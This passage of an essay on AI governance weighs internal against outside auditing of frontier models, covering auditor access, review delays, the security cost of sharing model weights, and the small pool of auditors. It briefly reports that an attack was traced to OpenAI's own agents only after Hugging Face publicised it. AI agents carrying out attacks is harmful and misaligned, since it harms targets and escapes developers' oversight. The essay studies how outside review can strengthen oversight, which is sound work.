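The best argument for internal assessment is that a developer's staff can inspect a model during training, compare versions and ask the person who built a test what it was meant to measure. Barrett's team spent part of its time working out things that DeepMind's staff could have explained in minutes.

This is a strong reason for staff to do the first assessment, but a weak reason to exclude outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. OpenAI had far more access to its own agents than Hugging Face did, but traced the attack to them only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

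Outside review has also been slow so far. One round on DeepMind's safety case took three months, and a developer that expects to release another model by then may regard the findings as out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing what changes slowly less often than what changes quickly. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, respond to major releases and incidents, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically. Some delay would remain, but it may be worth accepting for a model that can do serious damage.

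Security concerns are harder to answer. Each person given access to a model's weights is another person an attacker might steal them from, and a detailed account of how safeguards fail could help someone get round them. At the lower assurance levels, auditors can avoid much of this risk by testing the model through an interface and reading sensitive documents on the company's premises. AAL-3 gives more people full access for years, so better auditing would itself add some security risk.

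Another reason Anthropic gives for moving gradually is that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports. The field is small. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the 2025 scoring and the proposal for assurance levels, and he helped conceive the review of DeepMind's safety case. If SaferAI's approach to risk has a blind spot, all three projects could share it. But some of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, so developers needn't wait for a large profession of experienced auditors before letting outsiders begin.
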